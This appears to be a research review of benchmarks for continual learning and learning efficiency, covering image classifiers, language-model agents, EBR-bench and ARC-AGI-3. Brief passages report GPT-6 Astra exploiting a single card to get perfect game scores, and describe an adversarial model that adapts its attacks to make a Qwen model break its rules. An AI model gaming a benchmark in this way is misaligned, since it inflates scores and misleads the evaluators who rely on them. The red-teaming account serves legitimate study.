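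Researchers also defend the limits on privacy grounds. But many benchmarks let the learning method choose a few examples to keep, whereas a real deletion request would specify which data must go. Hammoud and colleagues add that deleting the examples may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct them from a model's weights. A law that requires a system to lose all trace of someone's data would therefore require the model to forget what it learned from that data.

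A small device that learns on its own may have little memory, and a hospital may have to delete records after a set time. For users without such limits, *Forget Forgetting* (2025) recommends a middle course between storing almost nothing and retraining on everything. It finds that with plenty of stored examples, even simple replay performs well and takes much less computing time than full retraining. Benchmarks could cover both groups by reporting results at several storage limits.

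*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) tests a method that makes little attempt to learn continually. It stores examples as they arrive, keeping the classes balanced, and at test time trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples alone. This method had the best accuracy in almost all the paper's experiments, often by a large margin, and beat specialised methods in the settings they were designed for.

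*Rehearsal revealed* (2021) questions whether GDumb counts as continual learning, since nothing the network learns at one stage carries over to the next. That description is fair, but it makes GDumb's success more damaging to the benchmarks. If a method can outperform others after discarding everything its network has learned, the benchmarks give little reward for building on earlier learning.

GDumb does less well when the data change smoothly. On CLEAR, whose photos show how their subjects naturally changed over the years, it fell behind other simple methods. This suggests that its success came partly from being tested on sequences of unrelated tasks, where learning earlier tasks helps little with later ones.

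*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) replaced the features that networks learn from a stream with fixed random transformations of the pixels, and consistently got better results than methods designed for online learning. A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret without results from random features, simple replay and GDumb for comparison.

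## Benchmarks for language-model agents that learn from experience

A language-model agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a database or a command line. Most agents keep the same weights and learn only by adding to their context or notes. To test whether an agent learns from experience, evaluators can run it through the same sequence of tasks twice, once keeping its experience from task to task and once wiping its memory after every task, and compare the scores. A good score on the tenth task in a single run isn't enough evidence that the agent learned from the first nine, because it may have been good at such tasks already.

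### Six sequences of related tasks

*Continual Learning Bench*, released in June 2026, applies this method to six sequences.

| Sequence | Length | What an agent can learn | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels transmitters use, including silent ones | More channels become active, but the full set stays the same |
| Bug fixing | 19 issues | Where things are in a codebase and how to test it | The codebase, after nine issues |
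| Disease studies | 20 datasets | How patients' traits affect survival | The variables and patients that each study covers |
| Database questions | 40 questions | The layout and quirks of the tables | The database itself, halfway through |
| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed habits | The opponent, four times |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates for products and cities | The store whose data the agent sees, but not the growth rates |

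Asawa and colleagues admit a task sequence only if it meets three criteria: the tasks share a hidden structure, feedback helps with later tasks, and the starting score is well below the maximum, with a gap that better general training could not close. Two authors check each proposal, then two or three specialists in the field judge whether it is realistic, whether knowledge carries over between tasks, and whether performance should measurably improve. The specialists spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review.

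Two of the sequences fit the criteria loosely. The bug-fixing tasks come from tablib and tenacity, two public Python libraries whose code the models have probably seen in training. In the disease studies, the agent gets no score after each report, so it can check its conclusions only by comparing one study with another.

The database holds Amazon product reviews from three departments. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for the other two departments, and the column that marks verified purchases is named "vrf". The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that needs six queries to answer correctly at first and one later raises its score per question from 0.60 to 0.93.

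The database changes after question 20. Electronics gets a new column of updated prices, but the old column remains, so an old query still runs and returns outdated prices. Another new column, for verified purchases, has values in only 70% of its rows. According to the paper, agents must detect the change themselves, but Asawa said in an August talk on *Continual Learning Bench* that the model is told about it. If so, the task tests whether an agent can revise its beliefs, but not whether it can recognize that it needs to.

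### How the benchmark calculates gain

Gain is a system's reward with its experience minus its reward without it. The six sequences measure reward in different units, including queries saved, poker winnings and bits of information, so their gains can't simply be averaged. Asawa and colleagues divide each one by the most that the system could have gained:

normalized gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

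Suppose the maximum score is 1, and a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it. Its normalized gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. A stronger system that rises from 0.70 to 0.73 has a normalized gain of 0.03/0.30, or 10%. The stronger system scores higher both with and without experience, but experience closed a smaller share of its gap to the maximum score.

The result also depends on the choice of maximum. If no learner could score above 0.80, the two gains would be 37.5% and 30%, and the systems would look much more alike.

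Some of the maximum scores in *Continual Learning Bench* are out of reach. A perfect database score requires answering all 40 questions without a single exploratory query, including the first, when the agent doesn't yet know the table names. A perfect radio-monitoring score requires listing all 13 channels from the first scan, although the narrow ones are almost entirely silent for the first 30 scans. An ideal learner would therefore gain less than 100%, and nobody has measured how much less. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, is working on human baselines for some of the tasks.

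### The launch results

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 systems, all but one of them five times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context did best, with an average normalized gain of 25.4%. The table breaks this gain down using the published totals for each sequence.

| Sequence | Reward without experience | Reward with experience | Maximum | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
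| Database questions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Disease studies (bits) | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
| Poker (big blinds won per hand) | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |

Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the total gain, and the average for the other five sequences is 16%. In the sales sequence, each task provides only the past year's sales from one store, but the agent must forecast demand at all three stores. An agent with a memory can keep the earlier years' data and use all of it to make its forecasts. Much of the gain may therefore come from having more data, which an agent could get by saving files.

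According to the paper, keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Most of these systems ran on only one or two models, so the fairest comparison is between systems that ran on the same model. The table shows normalized gain in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them.

| How the system keeps its experience | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
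|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 6.2 ± 3.8 |
| Notes that the model writes and edits | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves relevant ones | 20.2 ± 5.9 | | |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of advice | 8.6 ± 2.5 | | |
| A coding agent that summarises old context (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | |

No memory system clearly beat the full history, but Mem0 matched its gain on GPT-5.4, and notes slightly exceeded it on Gemini. Results differed widely between sequences, which the averages don't show. ACE earned the highest reward of any system on bug fixing but gained almost nothing on radio monitoring, where the agent mainly has to remember a list of channels.

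### Weak and noisy baselines

In the disease studies, a system can show a large gain because its baseline, the score without experience, is weak. An agent would score zero by ignoring patients' traits and reporting the study's overall survival rate for every group. Sonnet 4.6 with notes averaged −0.079 bits without experience and −0.039 with it, which was the largest gain of the 12 systems on that sequence but also the lowest reward. GPT-5.4 with its full history scored about 0.05 bits with or without experience, so it had no gain but made much better predictions.

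The baseline can also be wrong by chance. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with experience but only once without it. For each sequence, they report the same margin of error for gain as for reward, so the margin for gain leaves out any noise in the baseline.

Differences in the baseline could substantially change GPT-5.4's measured gain. In the disease studies, its total reward without experience was 1.38 in the notes system and 0.99 in the full-history system. With memory wiped after every task, the two systems should be nearly identical, apart from any difference in their instructions. If the notes system had also started from 0.99, its average gain over all six sequences would have been 12.0% instead of 7.8%, a change of 4.2 points, which is larger than the stated margin of 3 points. Repeating the baseline runs would show how much of the difference between the two baselines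 is noise.

### When experience makes an agent worse

Experience sometimes lowered a system's score. Sonnet 4.6 won 2.64 big blinds per hand at poker when it started every hand afresh, but only 0.96 when it kept notes, perhaps because it applied notes about one opponent to the next. The published totals aren't broken down by opponent, so they can't confirm this explanation.

Asawa and colleagues say that systems often keep early false beliefs even after feedback shows that their answers are wrong. In his talk, Asawa suggested that a model may be confident in what it has already written down, which makes its notes harder to correct.

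One of the paper's detailed examples shows another problem. An agent forecasting sales of a bed frame in New York reacted to the latest result instead of combining several years of evidence. After deciding that it had forecast too many sales, it predicted about 228 a year with no growth. A year later it decided that this was too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580. Its overall score fell only slightly, from 0.945 before the first correction to 0.936 after it.

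In the other example, an agent in the disease studies reached its fifteenth dataset, which lacked the variables needed to identify 28 of the 36 patient groups. Earlier studies had included those variables. The agent decided that the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same survival rates. It earned 0.005 bits. The paper calls this a plasticity failure, but it better fits the benchmark's definition of a stability failure because the agent ignored older knowledge.

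That definition comes from splitting normalized gain into two parts. Stability is the part that comes from the first task of each variant, such as the first question on the original database and the first on the changed one:

stability = (share of tasks that open a variant) × (average gain on those tasks) / (maximum reward − average reward without experience)

Plasticity applies the same formula to all the other tasks, and stability and plasticity add up to the normalized gain. Sonnet 4.6 with notes had the highest stability, while Claude Code and keeping the full history gave the highest plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability.

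A low stability figure is weak evidence of forgetting, because very few tasks count towards it. Only two of the 40 questions in the database sequence are opening questions, and the agent has no experience when it answers the first. If an agent gained equally on the other 39 questions, only 1/39 of its total gain, or 2.6%, would count as stability, even though it had lost no knowledge across the change. Reporting the average gain per task on each side would avoid this problem.

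The published figures may not follow the formula either. The paper reports a stability of 13.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 on radio monitoring, but three opening scans out of 90 could contribute at most about 4%.

### The leaderboard and newer models

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only the 12 launch systems, so it had no scores for newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

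The leaderboard's figures for the original systems differ from the paper's, without explanation. The best gain on the leaderboard is 24.1%, achieved by both Sonnet 4.6 with its full history and Claude Code. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 outperforms the full history, 22.4% to 18.9%. The gap in overall reward between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is about 12 points in the paper but only 1.3 on the leaderboard, so the paper's evidence that the smaller model learned better is fragile.

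*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* gives results for some later models. Agents had 30 minutes for each machine-learning problem in a series, and either kept their session and files between problems or started afresh each time. The main measure is the score of the best solution found so far, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the 30 minutes. Keeping the session and files raised this average for all five agents, by 3.0 points for GPT-5.4, 6.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.5 for Claude Opus 5, 20.9 for Sonnet 4.6 and 21.3 for Kimi K3.

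The average advantage of experience across the five agents fell from 24.0 points after a quarter of the time to 1.2 points at the deadline. Only two agents were still ahead by then, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly worse with experience than without it.

An agent's score counts as zero in the average until it submits its first valid solution, so submitting early raises the average a lot. Kimi K3 submitted 9.2 minutes sooner with experience. If its first solution was worth 75 points, that alone would add 23 points to its average. An agent could save this time by reusing old code, without learning to solve the problems better.

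Another experiment gave agents only written insights from earlier tasks. Relevant insights changed where the agents started and what they tried, but did not consistently improve their final results. Most comparisons in the study use a single pair of runs. When the researchers repeated the main comparison three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the average gain of 6.1 points.

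### Replaying a board game

EBR-bench, from the research group Epoch AI, tests whether an agent improves by repeating an activity. The agent plays the first five days of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. The agent can take notes, and only its last few games count toward its score. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

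At the launch in July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs of the game and stayed far below an expert's score of 20. Newer models scored better than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

The models' weakest point was a rule called fatigue. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to damage and can play about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards per round and lasts about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and lasted about 8 rounds, and they did not improve at avoiding damage.

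The models also experimented too little. The strongest starting deck may allow twice the score of the weakest, and there are roughly 32 types, but each model played between half and all of its practice games with a single type. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's written advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. They therefore had trouble applying advice as well as working it out for themselves. A later guide with step-by-step instructions had a larger effect.

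Epoch AI has since added its own version of gain, which is an agent's better score from the last two games in a run of ten, minus the better score from two games by an agent that gets no practice and knows that both games count. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's regularly updated page, gains were around zero or negative in July. That finding is now out of date, because by October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained between 2 and 3.

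Overall scores also rose, and GPT-6 Astra and other frontier models now score higher on average than the median human player. Epoch AI had paid 15 people to learn the game for up to 60 hours each, under conditions close to the agents'. Thirteen stayed in the study, and the best completed all 21 objectives.

Part of the rise came from one card that lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting this card, which the benchmark now bans. Earlier models had used the card, but not to its full potential, and the best human player also relied on it. Discovering this trick is arguably a good example of learning from experience. But a test that depends on one discovery measures little of the rest of an agent's play, and Epoch AI wanted to measure skills such as managing fatigue and planning routes.

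The software replaces older text with a summary when the context reaches a set length, and the choice of length can affect scores as much as practice does. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the software summarized at 250,000 tokens instead of close to the model's limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change. These differences are about as large as the gains from practice that most frontier models showed in October.

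Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. It recommended requiring agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it is testing, but agreed that the benchmark probably understates how much the models could learn.

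### Controlling how tasks are related

In most of these sequences, it is hard to tell what an agent should have reused from an earlier task. AgentCL, also from June 2026, designs this reuse into controlled sequences for coding, research and language reasoning, where later tasks can draw on solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones. For comparison, it also includes "naive" sequences, which do not ensure that one task helps with the next.

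The naive sequences did little to distinguish memory designs, while the controlled ones separated them more clearly, especially by plasticity. This supports Asawa's argument against chaining together questions from existing tests. It also means that two memory systems may perform equally well only because the sequence gave them little to remember.

AgentCL also tests agents at several points. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how such benchmarks can measure performance on a first attempt, on a repeat with the memory frozen, and on held-out tasks. A rising score on a stream of changing tasks can't separate these, because the later tasks may be easier.

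Several benchmarks from autumn 2026 concern skills, which are procedures an agent stores and retrieves for later tasks. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), an agent practises on two basic tasks before attempting an advanced one that combines them. The benchmark compares this with attempting the advanced task without practice.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) shows that stored skills can interfere with each other even when the model's weights never change. Its agents repaired code over 12 rounds in which several kinds of task recurred. The researchers held the skills fixed and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. A skill that helped with one kind of repair could raise or lower overall performance, depending on whether the agent also retrieved it for the other kinds.

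Memory systems look more useful in *SCLATE* (2026), which ran ten models through 30 simulated workdays. Every memory setup beat no memory for every model. Adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in only 11 of 50 cases. These results don't contradict *Continual Learning Bench*, because *SCLATE* compared added memory systems against built-in memory, such as notes and skills, rather than against keeping the whole history in context.

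*Continual Learning Exam* uses 120 professional assignments, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the assignments. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would clear about 46% and complete about 24%. The scores are therefore consistent with an agent that learned nothing between levels, but learning could also have offset rising difficulty.

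The exam also reports a "gain", but defines it differently from *Continual Learning Bench*. Here it is the improvement when an agent that fails a level gets feedback and one more try, and the median was 5.3 points. Gain therefore measures how well agents correct their work on the current assignment. To show that earlier levels helped with later ones, evaluators would need to compare the agent with a copy that has no memory of the earlier levels.

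### Adapting to change and remembering what stays the same

The survey suggests a way to sort these benchmarks into tests of adaptation, retention and transfer. Adaptation tests change facts, preferences or tools, retention tests add a delay filled with other updates, and transfer tests use new tasks with the same hidden structure as earlier ones.

Only three of the six sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* include a real change of this kind: the database changes, the poker opponent is replaced, and the bug fixing moves to another codebase. In the other three, the data look different from one task to the next but the underlying facts stay the same. An agent can do well on radio monitoring, for example, by never forgetting a channel. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history gained an average of 17% on the sequences with real changes and 34% on the others.

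The 17% only partly measures adaptation, because half of the database questions come before anything changes and gains on those count equally. Evaluators could isolate adaptation with a third run that erases the agent's memory only once, at the moment of the change. If that agent did better afterwards than one with its full history, the old experience was doing more harm than good. Scores on the first few questions after the change would measure resistance, and later scores would measure recovery.

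Nothing in EBR-bench changes between playthroughs, so it measures whether an agent can master an unfamiliar task, not whether it can adapt when the rules change.

The sequences are also short, at 12 to 120 tasks. Keeping everything in context works best when everything fits, so its lead might not last over thousands of tasks. Asawa lists longer sequences among the next steps for *Continual Learning Bench*, but they may not always be more informative. Epoch AI tried 18 playthroughs instead of 10 and dropped the longer runs because they made little difference and cost much more.

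None of the systems in *Continual Learning Bench* updates its weights. The gain formula would still apply to a system that did, since evaluators could get the baseline by restoring the original weights after every task. Asawa expects weight-updating methods to matter most in the long run, but doubts that many current ones would do well on realistic tasks.

Testing agents that train on their experience would also require measuring abilities that the task sequence doesn't use. An agent that trains on a database might lose some of its ability to translate French, whereas writing notes about the database would leave that ability intact. Gain covers only the tasks in the sequence, so an agent could score well despite such a loss.

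## Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Gain also doesn't account for the resources a system used to achieve it. Suppose two methods of updating the conservation group's classifier both reach 88% accuracy at a new camera, one with 200 labelled photos and the other with 5,000. A volunteer who labels 100 photos an hour would need two hours for the first and 50 for the second. If the second method reached 89%, a ranking by final accuracy would still place it first.

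### What to count besides accuracy

| Resource | A possible measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelled examples needed to reach a chosen accuracy | Examples from pretraining, before the test began |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations, or hours on stated hardware, for all training and predictions | Whether the work finishes before the next input arrives |
| Memory | Bytes kept from one task to the next, including weights, old examples and notes | How often the system has to read them |
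| Trials | Actions or attempts, including failed ones | How much harm each failure does |

A method can often use less of one resource by using more of another. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) compared learners after equal numbers of trials. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to follow a set of rules while another model, posing as a user, tried to make it break them and adapted its attacks as the Qwen model improved. The Qwen model faced 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. On groups it had not yet reached, it followed the rules 28.3% of the time with earlier examples in its context, and 61.2% of the time when a form of self-distillation updated its weights.

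Training got more out of each attempt by storing and reusing it. With a simpler reinforcement-learning method, performance improved as the maximum time an attempt was stored rose from one weight update to 25. At 50 updates, training became unstable because the model had changed too much since it made the stored attempts. The comparison gave training and learning in context the same number of trials but not the same amount of computation, since training ran on a second processor that learning in context doesn't need.

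### Equal computation and streams that do not wait

Most continual-learning benchmarks pause the data while a method trains, so they don't penalize slow methods. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* gave each method the same amount of computation on two large image collections. None of the established methods beat simple replay that draws stored examples at random. This held for sequences of 20 to 200 steps and for several budgets. Some of the losing methods run a copy of the old model on each example to preserve its outputs, while simple replay can use that computation to train on more examples.

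In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023), Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues used CLOC, the stream of dated Flickr photos, and did not pause it while a method trained. A method that was still training when new photos arrived could not learn from some of them and had to predict with out-of-date weights. A simple baseline again beat the more elaborate methods. But a network can raise its online accuracy on CLOC by exploiting runs of photos from the same place, as Hammoud and colleagues showed, so part of the baseline's advantage may come from having seen the latest photos.

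The ranking of two methods can flip when computation time is taken into account, as an invented example shows. Photos arrive once a second, and a simple method needs exactly one second to train on each. After n training photos, its error rate is 10/√n. A more elaborate method learns more from each photo, with an error rate of 7/√n, but needs four times as much computation per photo.

If the stream pauses while each method trains, both methods train on 10,000 photos, and the elaborate one has the lower error rate, 7% against 10%. If the photos arrive at the simple method's pace, the elaborate method trains on only 2,500 of them, and its error rate is 14%, higher than the simple method's 10%.

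On these curves, four times as much data halves the error, so the elaborate method would have to halve the error at equal data just to match the simpler one. More generally, if error falls as n^(−b), where n is the number of examples, a method that takes c times as long per example has to cut the error at equal data by a factor of more than c^b to do better in the same training time.

The result depends on how fast photos arrive. If one arrived every four seconds, both methods would keep up and the more elaborate one would perform better. Camera traps that take a few hundred photos a day leave plenty of time for training, so the conservation group has little reason to choose a method for its speed, though speed might matter for a robot.

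Energy and memory matter most on small devices. NeuroBench, a benchmark framework for brain-inspired algorithms and hardware, includes a test in which a network learns new spoken words in stages, from a few examples of each. It reports the network's memory use and number of operations alongside its accuracy. Operation counts are only a rough guide to energy use, because the energy per operation varies between chips and moving data also takes energy.

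### The price of a point of gain

For language-model agents, the simplest common measure of cost is money. *Continual Learning Bench* reports the cost of running all six of its sequences once, which gives a cost per percentage point of normalized gain.

| System | Gain | Cost of a run | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 16.4% | $7.6 | $0.46 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.3 | $0.91 |
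| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | $18.4 | $0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% | $30.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.4, notes | 7.8% | $14.3 | $1.83 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 8.6% | $62.8 | $7.30 |

ACE cost about 16 times as much per point as Gemini 3 Flash with its full history, but the two systems use different models. ACE cost eight times as much per point as GPT-5.4 with its full history, so the choice of model accounts for the remaining factor of two.

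The revised figures on the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still show the contrast, with a gain of 15.5% for $7.60 against 7.7% for $62.75. Much of ACE's cost produced no gain. On radio monitoring, ACE cost $3.96 and gained almost nothing, while GPT-5.4 with its full history cost $1.93 and had the largest gain of any system.

A model with a higher price per point can be the better buy for someone who needs the extra points. Sonnet 4.6 costs more per point than GPT-5.4, but it gains 5.3 more points for another $12, or about $2.26 per extra point. The prices per point are also imprecise. GPT-5.4's gain has a margin of error of 9.1 points either way, so its true price per point could plausibly be between $0.63 and $1.67.

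The ratio is also mismatched because gain is a difference between two runs, while cost is the total for the run with experience, including what the agent would have spent without learning anything. It would be better to divide by the extra cost of learning, which could even be negative if experience lets an agent finish later tasks in fewer steps.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed making efficiency the definition of intelligence. He argued that developers can buy skill at almost any single task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone says little about the ability to learn. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. Leaving out the weights he gives to tasks and to routes of learning, the measure is an average of

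generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

for a system that reaches a set level of skill. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system's experience reveals about it. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Chollet defined all three through the lengths of the shortest programs that would produce certain results. No general procedure can compute those lengths, so a practical test needs a substitute.

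His first substitute was a set of puzzles with coloured grids, each with only a few worked examples. The puzzles limited how many examples a system saw during the test, but not how much it could prepare beforehand. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the puzzles, the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on the second version.

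The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, counts actions instead. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and the games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

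If an agent takes a actions to complete a level and the human baseline is h, its score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

Squaring heavily penalizes trial and error. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. (The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but its printed formula allows 132%.) Later levels count more, so the weights in a five-level game are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games.

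Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level, and an agent completes the first three levels in 20, 40 and 25 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.64, so its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64) / 15 = 22.8%

Completing three levels efficiently would have earned 40%.

To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public play each game for the first time. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. People who gave up don't count, so the baseline is better than a typical player's performance. When the foundation claims that humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten players solved each one.

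The foundation stops an agent that uses five times the human median on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, which is true for that level, where the agent could earn at most 4%. But the agent also can't play later levels, which carry more weight and where it might have done better.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. The rules were slightly harsher then, because the baseline was the second-best of the ten players and models got no credit for beating it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37%. In the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%.

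Later results use one of two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with recent standard-setup scores from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
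|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory affects the score so much that the leading models rank differently under the two setups. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with settings that kept its reasoning and condensed its history. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

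ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model with its provider adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a frontier model works out the rules, it usually acts about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that even models that could solve the games would need many more actions than people.

GPT-6 Astra is much less cost-efficient than the human players. At its highest reasoning setting, it cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each. The human players received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. That pay mostly covers people's time, so these figures don't compare energy use. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session of nine games, but gives no energy figure for the model.

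More reasoning lowered the total cost. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra cost $49,791 and scored 35.2% with no extended reasoning, but cost $26,098 and scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting. The cost of a single step can therefore be a poor predictor of the cost of the whole task.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that the organization also runs contests on Kaggle, a competition site, with strict limits on computation. The best entry in the 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* contest scored 72.6%, according to Faisal. However, its makers built it for these games, so its prior knowledge includes their own work on the problem.

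### Experience from before the test

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the previous contest, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. Chollet's definition is broader because its denominator includes all of a system's relevant prior knowledge. A model trained on thousands of similar games may need few actions in a new one, but the score doesn't account for that training.

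The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. While solving one, Gemini 3 referred to colours by the puzzles' usual code numbers, although the prompt never mentioned the code. For *ARC-AGI-3* the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which prevents some shortcuts from working. In an early test, software that researchers had written around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

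Opus 5 came out after the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's fourfold lead over the previous record with its results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 only tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar puzzles, though his test cannot identify the training data. The newer models' near-perfect scores show that they can learn these games in very few actions, but not how much earlier experience that ability required.

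### Efficiency is not robustness

The rules in *ARC-AGI-3* are fixed and deterministic, so a high score is not evidence that an agent would notice if a familiar key stopped working. The scoring may also discourage agents from checking. An agent that matched a 20-action baseline, then used one more action to confirm that an old rule still held, would lose 9 points on that level.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that counting actions also captures risk, since fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards. But a harmless action and a disastrous one add the same amount to the count. In a game with an undo key or several lives, the main consequence of a mistake is the extra actions needed to recover from it, which the count includes. Outside such games, an agent could delete the wrong database in a single action, and the count would not reflect the damage.

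The same distinction determines when speed of recovery is a fair measure of the harm a shift has done. Suppose a shift raises a system's error rate by D, and the extra error then shrinks with each example in proportion to e^(−n/τ), where τ sets how slowly the system recovers. The total number of extra mistakes is about

D × τ

If two systems have the same initial drop in accuracy, the one that recovers twice as fast makes half as many extra mistakes. Recovery speed is then a fair measure of harm, as long as each mistake does about the same damage and the damage can be repaired. A wildlife survey may meet these conditions, because someone can relabel the photos later.

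When the drops differ, even the total number of mistakes can be misleading. A system with D = 40 points and τ = 50 examples makes about 20 extra mistakes in all, and so does one with D = 5 points and τ = 400. The first system makes 17 of them in the first 100 inputs, and the second only 4. For a filter that blocks malicious prompts, the first pattern is more dangerous, because attackers who notice the weakness can rush to send prompts before the filter adapts.

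Measuring recovery by the number of examples needed can also hide how long a system stays unreliable. If the first system needs a person to label each example, at ten a day, 50 examples take five days. Where a burst of errors could do lasting harm, evaluators should report the highest number of mistakes in any short period and the hours spent below an acceptable level of accuracy, whatever the total score.
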